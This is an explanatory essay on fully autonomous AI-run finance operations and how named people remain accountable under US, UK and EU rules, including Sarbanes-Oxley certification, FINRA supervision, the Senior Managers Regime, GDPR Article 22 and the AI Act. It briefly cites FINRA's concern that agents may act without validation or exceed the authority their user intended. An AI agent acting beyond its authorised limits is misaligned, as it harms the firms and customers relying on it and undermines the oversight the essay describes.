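# Fully autonomous finance operations and human accountability in regulated industries

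## The goal of autonomous finance and the meaning of accountability

Autonomous finance is finance work that AI agents carry out from start to finish, without a person approving each step. An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through other software, for example by posting a ledger entry or sending a payment. Software vendors, consultancies and some chief financial officers (CFOs) aim to achieve this in the next few years. Regulated firms and listed companies must still have named people who are accountable for this work. Whether autonomous finance is compatible with that requirement depends on what the goal involves and what accountability means.

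Finance operations are the routine work of recording, paying, collecting, reconciling, reporting and lending. In a company that makes furniture, one department does nearly all of this. Clerks pay suppliers ("procure-to-pay"), collect money from customers ("order-to-cash") and run the payroll. At the end of each month accountants "close the books", which means they record everything that belongs to the period, check that the records agree with each other and with the bank, and finalise the figures that managers and investors will see. PwC's *Autonomous close* (2025), a page from the accounting firm's Australian arm, puts the close at up to 70 per cent of the working time of financial controllers (the accountants who run the books) and their teams.

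A bank also has a department like this, which pays its electricity bill and closes its books. But the bank's business is moving money for its customers and granting them credit. If the furniture maker's software pays the wrong supplier, the loss falls mostly on the company and its owners, whereas if a bank's software wrongly refuses a mortgage, it harms a customer, and a financial regulator may want to know how it happened. Both kinds of work count as finance operations, but different law applies to them, and an adoption figure for one is a poor guide to adoption of the other.

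### Who holds the goal

OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar (2026), writes in *What building an AI-native finance function taught me* that her department has two ambitions, a "zero-day close" and a forecast that updates itself continuously. CFO Dive, citing the finance software company Yooz, defines a zero-day close, also called a "continuous" or "touchless" close, as recording and completing transactions as they happen, so that little or no work remains when the month ends. OpenAI has not yet achieved either ambition ("We are still building toward both ambitions"). Friar says the AI prepares explanations and flags exceptions, while finance staff validate the numbers and own "the final sign-off". The stakes are higher than for most private companies, since OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American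 public.

Airwallex, a payments company that began in Melbourne, goes further. When it raised $320 million in June 2026, its chief executive, Jack Zhang, said the money would speed its move into "autonomous finance". *Airwallex expands from cross-border payments to autonomous finance* (Gordon, 2026) describes one of the resulting products, T:0, as a bookkeeping system that can run a company's whole financial department on its own. Airwallex's president, Lucy Liu, compared it to assisted driving in a Tesla: "You still have someone in the driver's seat, but the car really drives itself." A funding announcement carried by FF News refers to "a fully autonomous finance department". Airwallex says on its site that it has built more than fifty agents, and that people can step in or set approval checkpoints, "but the day-to-day operations run themselves".

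A regulator is also examining the controls at Airwallex, which sells self-running finance. In January 2026 AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that polices money laundering, ordered the company to bring in an external auditor because the agency suspected "serious noncompliance". Liu says that the company is cooperating fully and that the inquiry covers the whole industry. Gordon reports no link between the order and the company's agents.

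BCG makes the boldest forecast among the consultancies. It expects leading organisations to let agents run procure-to-pay, order-to-cash, expenses and payroll with full autonomy within two to five years, with people handling only the exceptions that the agents flag. BCG estimates that the staff needed for today's workflows could fall by half. It is more cautious about treasury (the management of a company's cash and borrowing), tax and risk, where it expects agents to assist experts. It gives the CFO the job of setting the thresholds at which a case goes to a person and deciding where AI may not act at all.

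BCG advises companies on this change, and Airwallex sells software for it. Pages like theirs are good evidence of what the goal is, but they don't show that anyone has reached it.

They also use the same words for different things. PwC's "autonomous close" includes agents that resolve exceptions by themselves under set policies, yet PwC defines the AI involved as working "with a human in the loop for review". Oracle's *The Dawn of Touchless Finance Operations* describes a ledger agent that drafts journal entries "for review and approval". BlackLine, another vendor, groups continuous close, touchless operations and autonomous finance together, then describes automation as a way to speed up human judgement rather than replace it. Finance chiefs talk the same way. *In 2026 CFOs predict AI transformation, not just efficiency gains* (Estrada, 2025) collected predictions from more than a dozen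 of them. Marie Myers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that the company's agents "will automate quarterly close", and that success would depend partly on human oversight. Mike Weiner of Genpact, a business services company, said that its agents for paying suppliers were already bringing "greater touchless processing", a phrase that does not specify how often a person still steps in.

"Autonomous" can describe work done by a machine whether or not a person approves it. Accountability depends mostly on that approval, so the two cases need clearer labels.

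### Five roles for the person

The most useful labels for autonomy come from *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, asked Sheldon Mills to carry it out. The review's "autonomy spectrum" draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) and sorts systems by the role left to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

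Suppose the furniture maker ordered 1,000 drawer runners at £12 each and the supplier billed £12,000, but the warehouse counted only 960 on delivery. The company owes £11,520 for now. The usual safeguard is a three-way match, in which someone compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before the company pays. This is a typical internal control, a procedure that prevents or detects errors and fraud in financial records.

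When the human is the **operator**, the AI is a tool. A clerk has it read the invoice and fill in the supplier, the amount and the due date. She does the matching herself, notices that 40 runners are missing, rings the warehouse, enters the bill and pays it.

As a **collaborator**, she shares the matching work with the AI. The AI lines up the three documents and highlights the discrepancy. She confirms the count with the warehouse, the AI drafts a query to the supplier, and she rewrites the second paragraph because she knows the man who will read it.

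Mills describes the **consultant** role in two different ways. In the summary of the review, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. Later, the AI leads and the human gives guidance, which fits the label better because the system is consulting the person. In that version, the AI works out a plan for the invoice (pay £11,520 now and request a credit note for the other £480) and asks the clerk whether the company would rather withhold the full payment until the missing runners arrive, and she tells it to pay.

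A person acting as **approver** comes in only at the end. The agent matches the documents, prepares the ledger entry, writes to the supplier and sets up the payment, but the £11,520 stays in a queue until a manager releases it. In Mills, the human authorises "key steps" and not necessarily every step, so a company could let the agent post the ledger entry unaided and require a person's approval only for the payment.

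When the human is an **observer**, nobody releases the payment. Some months earlier, the company's financial controller authorised the agent to pay known suppliers up to £25,000 where invoice and delivery differ by less than 5 per cent, and required it to send everything else to a person. The gap on this invoice is 4 per cent, so the agent pays £11,520 overnight, books it and asks for the credit note. The controller may see the payment as one line in a weekly report, or may never look at it. The controller decided in advance that invoices like this one should be paid, but nobody decided to pay this particular invoice.

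"Fully autonomous" here means the observer role, in which people set limits in advance and review results afterwards, but no one approves individual actions. People are still involved, but how closely they watch varies widely. Liu's driver watches the road the whole time and can take the wheel, whereas a controller who reads a weekly report finds problems only after they have happened.

Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous. Mills says the harder problems of consent, accountability and redress arise in the observer role, because the human there is "no longer making each decision". Mills also doubts that full autonomy would suit public attitudes in the UK or the current rules, while judging those rules sound overall.

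### How far adoption has gone

The best figures for financial firms come from a survey that Mills also relies on, published in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The Centre surveyed 352 firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions) between October 2025 and January 2026. Some 81 per cent were at least piloting AI of some kind, but only 14 per cent regarded it as transformational for their strategy. Fifty-two per cent were at least piloting agentic AI, with 29 per cent running pilots and 23 per cent further along.

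The 52 per cent figure for the industry's use of agents does not measure how many firms are in the observer role. The Cambridge Centre defines agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives through autonomous sequences of several actions, which includes agents that stop for a manager's approval as well as those that do not. Mills adds that most of this deployment remains limited in scope and subject to human oversight.

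The figures for the finance department are lower. About 11 per cent of the firms had fully deployed AI of any kind in finance and financial planning, and another 26 per cent had it in a pilot or in development. For process automation in general, the shares were 32 and 47 per cent. Finance is one of the areas where financial firms use AI least, although vendors describe the department as nearly ready to run itself.

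Even these numbers probably overstate the industry's progress. Firms volunteered to take part and rated their own maturity, and the Cambridge Centre warns that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Smaller institutions are over-represented, and more than a third of the firms had 50 employees or fewer. A thirty-person fintech with one agent in a pilot counts as much as a global bank. But the fieldwork ended in January 2026 and the technology has advanced a lot since, so today's shares could be higher than the survey's.

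In *An agentic bank?*, published by Risk.net, a trade publication for risk managers, Alexander and Xiao (2026) recommend taking such claims "with a pinch of salt", arguing that the industry has neither a clear definition of "agentic" nor a way to gauge the return on its investment. Other sources support both points. Mills observes that firms now apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. In the Cambridge survey, 55 per cent of firms, and 76 per cent of the large ones, found the value of their AI hard to measure.

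Evident's *Why agentic is so hard* reports that even BNY and Capital One, two American banks that have launched agentic tools, keep humans in the loop "at every turn". One executive told Evident that it was hard to understand why agents act as they do, and that monitoring them gets harder as their tasks grow more complex. In American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, Ravi Khokar of the consultancy Capgemini estimates that "less than 10% or so" of banks have put critical workloads into production with AI.

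Ordinary companies may have moved faster, at least in paying suppliers. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of finance teams already run AI in accounts payable, while 39 per cent have built the operating model to use it at scale. BlackLine cites a survey of mid-sized businesses by the accounting firm RSM that found a similar gap, with 86 per cent having brought AI into their operations and 36 per cent having fully embedded it in core processes. Neither pair of figures distinguishes AI that reads invoices from agents that pay them. BCG's *Applying Agentic AI in the Finance function for transformative impact* (2026) places most finance functions at the "copilot" stage, where AI is roughly an assistant that a person prompts. That puts them somewhere around operator or collaborator. As a consultancy, BCG has an interest in telling clients that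 they are behind, but its estimate agrees with the other estimates.

So the observer role looks rare so far. Of the companies above, Airwallex comes closest to claiming it for its own operations, though even it mentions checkpoints.

### What "accountability" covers

Firms that describe these systems nearly always promise that people will remain accountable. Friar writes that "People own the result". This promise can mean at least four things, which the invoice example helps to distinguish. Suppose a fraudster had changed the bank details in the supplier's record, and the agent, acting within its limits, had sent the £11,520 to the fraudster.

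One meaning of accountability is a *named role*. For example, a document written before anything goes wrong lists the controller as the person responsible for supplier payments, so everyone knows whom to contact about a problem. Being named does not by itself penalize the controller or explain what went wrong.

Another is *answerability*, which means the controller is both able and obliged to give reasons. She would have to explain why the limits allowed a payment so soon after a change of bank details, whether anyone had tested that case, and what she did with the weekly reports. Ability matters as much as obligation, because a controller who doesn't know why the agent acted as it did can't explain it, even if she has a duty to.

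*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. The furniture maker very likely still owes its supplier £11,520, even if everyone was careful, because liability can exist without personal fault. A company can insure against many liabilities, and it can meet a liability without finding out who did what.

Accountability also involves *sanction*, the consequence that follows when someone judges that the conduct fell short. A court or regulator may impose a fine or an industry ban, or an employer may withhold a bonus or dismiss the person without going to court.

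These four kinds of accountability often occur separately. A company can pay a supplier twice without asking anyone to explain why. A controller can explain her actions fully and convincingly and face no penalty, which is often the right result. A junior clerk can lose his job over a payment he had no power to stop, which most people would call scapegoating. A vendor that promises "clear accountability" but means only that a name appears on a chart is offering the least demanding of the four kinds.

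In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies, but the scheme also applies to finance. The controller's forum might be her CFO, the board's audit committee or the external auditor. A bank executive also answers to a regulator. One person can face several forums over the same event, and they will ask about different things. An auditor wants to know whether the figures are right, while a regulator may care more about what happened to the customers.

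In Bovens's account, the named role identifies the actor, answerability is the actor's explaining and justifying, and sanction is one of the consequences that may follow. Liability fits less neatly because a court can impose it at the end of such an exchange, but it can also arise without one. Answerability is central to the account, so a firm that loses it but keeps the other three retains little accountability.

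Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors disagree on who the actor should be when AI is involved. The Cambridge Centre found that 38 per cent of regulators would place primary responsibility on the regulated institution, their most common answer. Only 18 per cent of financial firms and 16 per cent of AI vendors said the same; both groups most often preferred to decide case by case. That preference fits poorly with the observer role, which depends on limits that someone sets in advance. If nobody decides until after a loss who must explain those limits, each candidate has good reason to blame another.

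Approval comes before a payment and explanation comes after it, so Bovens's definition does not require the same person to do both. A controller who never saw the invoice can still be called to account for the limits she set, the agent she chose and the checks she ran or skipped. It is less clear that this amounts to answering for the payment, since she may be answering only for her own decisions. Some philosophers think that in such cases nobody can properly answer for the resulting harm, and they call this a responsibility gap.

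When people move from approving invoices to observing the process, no person approves each payment. Someone will still want to know, perhaps a year later, why a particular payment was made. Can a person remain accountable for a payment that no person approved?

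## When the law asks a person to answer and when it asks a person to decide

Most of the law on finance operations requires a person to answer for the work, whether a clerk, a program or an agent carries it out. A smaller group of rules, most of them European, requires a person to take part in the decision, or at least to be available to make it again. Paying a supplier and closing the books fall almost entirely under the first kind of rule. Refusing someone a loan falls under both kinds, and is where a firm is most likely to break the law just by letting an agent work alone.

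### What an American finance chief signs

Suppose the furniture maker listed its shares in New York and filed the same reports as an American company. Its CFO would be subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. For each annual and quarterly report, Section 302 requires the chief executive and the CFO to certify that they have reviewed it, that as far as they know it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact, and that the figures fairly present the company's finances. A fact is material if it would matter to an investor.

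In the rest of the certificate, the two officers accept responsibility for internal controls. They certify that they designed the controls so that material information reaches the officers, tested the controls' effectiveness within the 90 days before the report, and published their conclusions. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or staff with a significant role in them. The report must also disclose significant changes to the controls, so a company that replaces its payment clerks with an agent may have to tell its investors.

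None of this requires a person to post an entry or release a payment. If OpenAI completes its listing, Friar will sign these certificates whether staff or agents closed the books, and she will need good grounds for doing so.

The certificate covers only what the officer knows, but a CFO gains little by knowing less. She must also design controls that would bring material errors to her attention, and certify that she has done so. If she never heard that the agent was misposting invoices, she can truthfully certify that she knew of no error, but her certification of the controls now looks doubtful.

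Agents make this harder because they repeat their mistakes. A clerk who pays for 40 drawer runners that never arrived costs the company £480, which is too little to matter to investors. Suppose instead that an agent paid the billed amount, not the delivered amount, on £50 million of purchases a year, and that every delivery was 4 per cent short. Each invoice would fall within the controller's 5 per cent tolerance, but the company would overpay by £2 million a year. If its annual pre-tax profit were £20 million, the overpayment would be 10 per cent of profit, twice the 5 per cent that accountants often use as a first test of materiality.

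Section 404 also requires management to state each year that it is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and to assess whether those controls were effective at year-end. At larger companies the external auditor must also attest to that assessment, although the Act exempts smaller issuers and "emerging growth companies", which are mostly companies that recently went public. Controls can fail the assessment before any error has occurred, because a "material weakness" exists whenever there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error. A CFO who uses an agent in accounts payable therefore needs evidence about its error rate and the checks around it, even in a year without a known mistake.

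An older provision suggests that those controls need not include a human approval. Since 1977 the Securities Exchange Act has required companies to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". A manager who releases the £11,520 gives specific authorisation. The controller's standing instruction to pay known suppliers up to £25,000 is general authorisation, and the Act allows either. Companies have relied on general authorisation for decades, for example when software reorders screws once stock falls to a set level. The observer role fits this language well while the agent stays within its limits. If the agent interprets a limit in a way the controller never intended, it is much less clear that management authorised the payment.

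American auditing standards accept controls that run without people. They let an auditor reduce the yearly testing of a fully automated control if the program has not changed since the last test, because ordinary software does the same thing every time. Agents may not be that consistent. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that these agents do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs. They add that vendors update the underlying models, so a firm may not be running the version it validated. A ledger agent built on a vendor's model could have the same problems. Its owner can't simply reuse the evidence that supported the old automated three-way match, and will probably have to test throughout the year.

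The criminal penalties come from section 906, codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1350. It requires a separate written statement with each report that contains financial statements. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. Both offences require knowledge, so a CFO who honestly relied on an agent's wrong figures has committed neither.

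An executive who did nothing wrong may still lose money. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the chief executive and chief financial officer repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares when misconduct forces the company to restate its accounts. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the misconduct need not be theirs. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022 directs stock exchanges to require listed companies to recover incentive pay that executives would not have earned on the corrected figures, even if there was no misconduct. An AI agent's mistake can trigger that rule, and an executive may then have to repay money without any finding about her conduct.

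Listed companies in Britain face a milder requirement, under which no individual has to sign under threat of prison. For financial years beginning in or after January 2026, the UK Corporate Governance Code says the board should declare whether the company's material controls were effective, or explain why it has made no declaration.

The same design appears outside finance. An American hospital that treats patients under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, files a yearly cost report with the government. Software can assemble the whole report, but the hospital's administrator or CFO must sign it and certify that, to the best of his or her knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete and comes from the hospital's books. The form carries a warning that falsification can lead to fines or imprisonment.

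### The broker's supervisor

American brokerage firms must reserve some work for people. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees these firms under the SEC, requires each of them in Rule 3110 to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must designate a registered principal, a manager who has passed a qualifying examination, for each type of business it conducts. Its procedures must also provide for a principal to review the firm's securities transactions and record that review in writing.

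The principal doesn't have to study every trade, because FINRA allows a risk-based system that focuses on the trades most likely to involve a violation. Principals can also delegate parts of the review, though they remain responsible for it, and the review can take place after the trade. An agent may therefore place trades, and may screen other people's trades for signs of misconduct, without a person approving each one, but it can't be the principal. A brokerage that wanted to supervise trades entirely without people would need FINRA to change the rule.

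FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, lists the risks that an agent may act without human validation, exceed the authority its user intended, or take so many steps that nobody can easily trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. The report creates no new duties. A firm does not break Rule 3110 merely by letting an agent act without prior approval, but after a failure FINRA could ask why the firm had ignored the suggestions.

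American bank supervisors have provided less guidance. For more than a decade, their main text on testing and monitoring models was a letter called SR 11-7. Ren and colleagues note that its April 2026 replacement describes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and excludes both from its scope. Banks are still responsible for their agents, but they have to work out for themselves what counts as adequate testing.

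### How the Senior Managers Regime works

In Britain the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives of financial firms personally responsible for defined areas of the business. Parliament created it after the financial crisis of 2008, when regulators struggled to connect failures at banks with particular executives. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities that sets out what he or she is in charge of. At a bank, the CFO usually answers for the production and integrity of the financial information, so an agent that closes the books falls within her area of responsibility. The regime does not cover the furniture maker, whose controller answers to her employer and the auditors.

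The core of the regime is the *duty of responsibility*. The FCA shares enforcement with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Either can act against an executive when four things are true:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The executive was a senior manager at the time.
- The breach happened in an activity that she was responsible for managing.
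- She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach occurring or continuing.

The regulator has to prove all four. Under legislation Parliament passed in 2013, a manager would have had to show that she took reasonable steps once the regulator had shown a breach in her area, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016.

The burden of proof matters more when no person approved the individual act. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly refuses 300 mortgage applications. Under the approver role, an investigator could ask the approving employee what he had seen and why he agreed. Under the observer role, the regulator has to show that a competent manager would have tested the agent more thoroughly, set tighter limits or noticed the refusals sooner. The FCA also commits in its enforcement guidance to judging a manager by what she could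 have known at the time.

Poor records make that proof harder, but the conduct rules give a senior manager a reason to keep good ones. These separate standards of behaviour, which the regulator can enforce against her directly, require her to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulatory requirements. A manager who can't find out what her agent did will have difficulty showing that she controlled it.

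Another conduct rule requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that she delegates her responsibilities only to "an appropriate person" and that she oversees the delegate effectively. In its guidance, the FCA looks at whether the delegate had the necessary capacity, competence, knowledge, seniority or skill. The FCA wrote this with employees in mind, and an agent is not a person in law, so there are two ways to apply the rule. On one reading, the agent is equipment, so a manager who uses it has delegated nothing and only the duty to control the business effectively applies. On the other, she has delegated to whoever runs the agent, perhaps the head of credit operations, and must check that this person understands the system and has the authority to stop it.

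The second reading requires more of the firm and seems closer to the rule's purpose, since it puts a competent human between the executive and the software. Under either reading, the senior manager can't pass her responsibility to the agent.

She may share it with colleagues, however. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the FCA and the PRA see no need for a special senior manager for AI. In many firms, attention will fall first on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer. But the law firm doubts that the executive in charge of lending or insurance claims could escape responsibility by pointing to those two. The FCA took a similar line when it first explained how its rules apply to AI. According to Out-Law News, it said that in larger firms the relevant senior manager would be responsible for "any use of AI" in an activity or business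 area.

### What counts as reasonable steps

The reasonable steps test leaves a manager unsure how much she has to do. Addleshaw Goddard illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A senior manager approves an AI tool for deciding consumer cases after it does well in testing. Her advisers warn that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly because of technical limits that nobody can yet remove, and she puts imperfect safeguards in place. The average time to reach an outcome falls from a month to two days. The outcome is the same as before in 95 per cent of cases, but in the other 5 per cent the tool fails badly and seriously harms customers.

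Addleshaw Goddard believes there are strong arguments that this manager is not "personally culpable", which FCA guidance requires for a breach of the conduct rules. Under that guidance, culpability depends on whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. She deployed the tool deliberately, but with good intentions and on good evidence. The firm still calls the matter "arguable" under the current regime.

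The example considers only her decision to approve the tool. If the tool handled 10,000 cases, 500 customers suffered serious harm, on different days. The duty applies when a breach continues as well as when it first occurs, so she may have acted reasonably in approving the tool in March but unreasonably in leaving it on in May, after complaints had begun to arrive. For an agent in the observer role, a regulator would probably spend more time on the monitoring than on the original approval, because the role leaves monitoring to people.

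Uncertainty of this kind led the Treasury Committee, the members of Parliament who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, to demand guidance. Its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. The Committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that worry about personal liability might be holding back adoption. It gave the FCA until the end of 2026 to publish practical guidance on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and on accountability under the Senior Managers Regime, including the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI.

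The Committee had also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the criticism, saying that existing frameworks already apply to AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the replies, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how its rules cover AI and to the Mills Review, which was still in progress. The Bank said its Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

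The Mills Review, published in July, gave the Committee some support. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, it found that the Senior Managers Regime is robust where AI supports human decisions, but that greater autonomy and opacity may make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful human control. Mills thought clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make firms more confident about adopting advanced AI. The FCA's own reviewer therefore favoured the same remedy as the Committee, which had started from a fear of harm, although he was also concerned with growth.

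The FCA has since added detail without writing new rules. In October it published examples of good and poor practice. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

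According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create, and what controls they need to manage those risks in real time and under stress.

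The statement also covers customers' own agents. A firm has to consider how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and whether to accept a payment that the agent instructs. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that, under separate FCA guidance for consumers, a customer can approve each transaction or let the agent operate within limits set beforehand. The regulator thus recognises both the approver role and the observer role as ways for a consumer to delegate, without requiring either.

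This settles who answers under British rules, but not how much a senior manager must do before she can say that she took reasonable steps. She has to understand an agent's autonomy and risks, but the reported expectations set no level of testing, monitoring or acceptable error. The FCA may prefer general principles, since a fixed standard for agents could be out of date within months and principles let supervisors ask more as the technology improves. But an executive then learns the standard only when somebody applies it to her. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that uncertainty about responsibility for third-party tools has already led some firms to hold off deploying them.

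### Rules that put a person in the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A firm may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. So a lender relying on either ground can sometimes lawfully refuse a loan without a human making the initial decision, provided that an employee with the power to reopen the case will review it if the applicant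 asks.

A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, because guidelines from European data protection authorities require the human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider the relevant data. An employee who confirms 400 refusals in a morning is unlikely to meet this standard.

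The Court of Justice of the European Union broadened the article's scope in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. The company provided the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only produced scores and its clients decided whether to lend.

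The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Here, the lender refused almost every applicant with a low score. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise lack protection. The lender would have a person nominally in charge who did not know how the score arose, and the scoring company that did know would have no duty under Article 22. The judges also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it.

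The ruling matters for finance work in which several agents pass results along a chain. For example, one agent might rate an applicant's reliability, a second set the terms, and an employee give final approval. If the employee nearly always follows the rating, then the rating is the decision that counts, and no person took part in it. More generally, a human approver satisfies a rule of this kind only if they sometimes refuse, or at least could.

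The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, removes some of the argument about the word "solely". It covers most consumer loans other than mortgages, and it gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee also took part. Applicants can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

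Britain has moved the other way. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser provisions. A firm can now fully automate most significant decisions, on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations on what that phrase covers. The data protection regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Ropes & Gray.

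In the EU, a deployer may let an agent refuse loans only if an exception applies. Britain generally allows this but requires the deployer to have people available afterwards. In both places, applicants must have a person they can turn to.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use and places its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. Two entries concern finance. One covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and the other covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list omits financial fraud detection, credit for companies, and motor and home insurance. It also omits paying suppliers, closing the books, trading, and managing a company's cash, so most of what vendors mean by autonomous finance falls outside these duties.

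Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 applies to the "deployer", here usually the bank or insurer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor how the system performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

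These duties do not require a person to approve each decision. The AI Act does have such a requirement where police or others identify someone from a distance by face or another bodily feature. In those cases, Article 14 generally forbids action until at least two people have separately confirmed the match. No similar rule applies to credit, so a bank could let a scoring system run continuously under the Act if competent employees watched it and had real power to override it or shut it down. Those employees would have the observer role, but they would need to be qualified for it. However, Article 22 of the GDPR also applies, and it is stricter than the AI Act about individual refusals.

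The duties were originally set to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2028 for others. The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring and insurance pricing. Until then, a European lender's duties to involve people come from data protection and consumer credit law.

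### Four workflows compared

All of these human-decision rules protect individuals, so a limited company that supplies drawer runners has no right to human intervention when an agent disputes its invoice. Some suppliers, however, are self-employed people. If the furniture maker's agent froze all payments to a carpenter who depended on its orders, he might argue that the decision affected him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. In payroll, an agent that calculates an agreed salary is unlikely to raise the same issue, but one that decides on its own to withhold an employee's pay could.

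The table shows how the rules apply to four workflows. Where the rules don't require a person to approve each action, a company may still require approval as an internal control, and many do.

| Workflow | Who must answer | What a person must do | Can an agent act without prior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger close at a company listed in the US | Chief executive and CFO, under Sarbanes-Oxley | Review and certify each report; assess the controls every year | Yes for the entries; an officer must sign the certificate |
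| Supplier payment | The same officers at a US-listed company; the senior manager for that area at a British bank | Set the authority in advance and keep effective controls | Yes, within what management has authorised |
| Consumer credit refusal in the EU | The lender, and also the scoring company where the lender draws strongly on its score | Reconsider the case on request; from December 2027, oversee the scoring system with power to override it | Only under an exception to Article 22 |
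| Consumer credit refusal in the UK | The lender and the senior manager for lending | Intervene on request and consider the applicant's challenge | Generally yes, with safeguards and tighter limits for sensitive data |
| Trade supervision at a US broker | The firm and its registered principals, under FINRA Rule 3110 | Review transactions on a risk basis and record the review | It can screen trades, but a principal must remain responsible for the review |

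## The case that delegation to agents leaves accountability intact

The law already holds someone accountable for closing the books and paying suppliers without requiring that person to approve each action. Supporters of delegation argue that large organisations have always worked this way, and that AI agents give them one more way to delegate.

The CFO of a large listed company certifies accounts built from millions of entries, almost none of which she has seen. Clerks typed some, and software generated many more, such as the monthly depreciation on each machine and the cost of each item that left the warehouse. Investors still rely on her certificate because she is vouching for the controls that produced the figures. If the company replaces its clerks with agents, her job is still to vouch for the controls.

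### The argument in five steps

1. A person can answer for work without doing it or seeing each piece of it.
2. A finance chief answers for a system of controls, which determines who or what may post an entry or send a payment, within what limits, and how errors come to light.
3. Someone who designs such a system and monitors it can answer for what it produces.
4. A finance chief can design and monitor a system that contains agents at least as well as one that contains clerks.
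5. Therefore, replacing clerks with agents changes who carries out the work, but the same person answers for it.

Premises 1 and 2 describe ordinary practice, and few people dispute them. Premise 4 is a factual claim about how reliable agents are and how well people can monitor them. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that designing and monitoring a system is enough to make a person accountable for its outputs.

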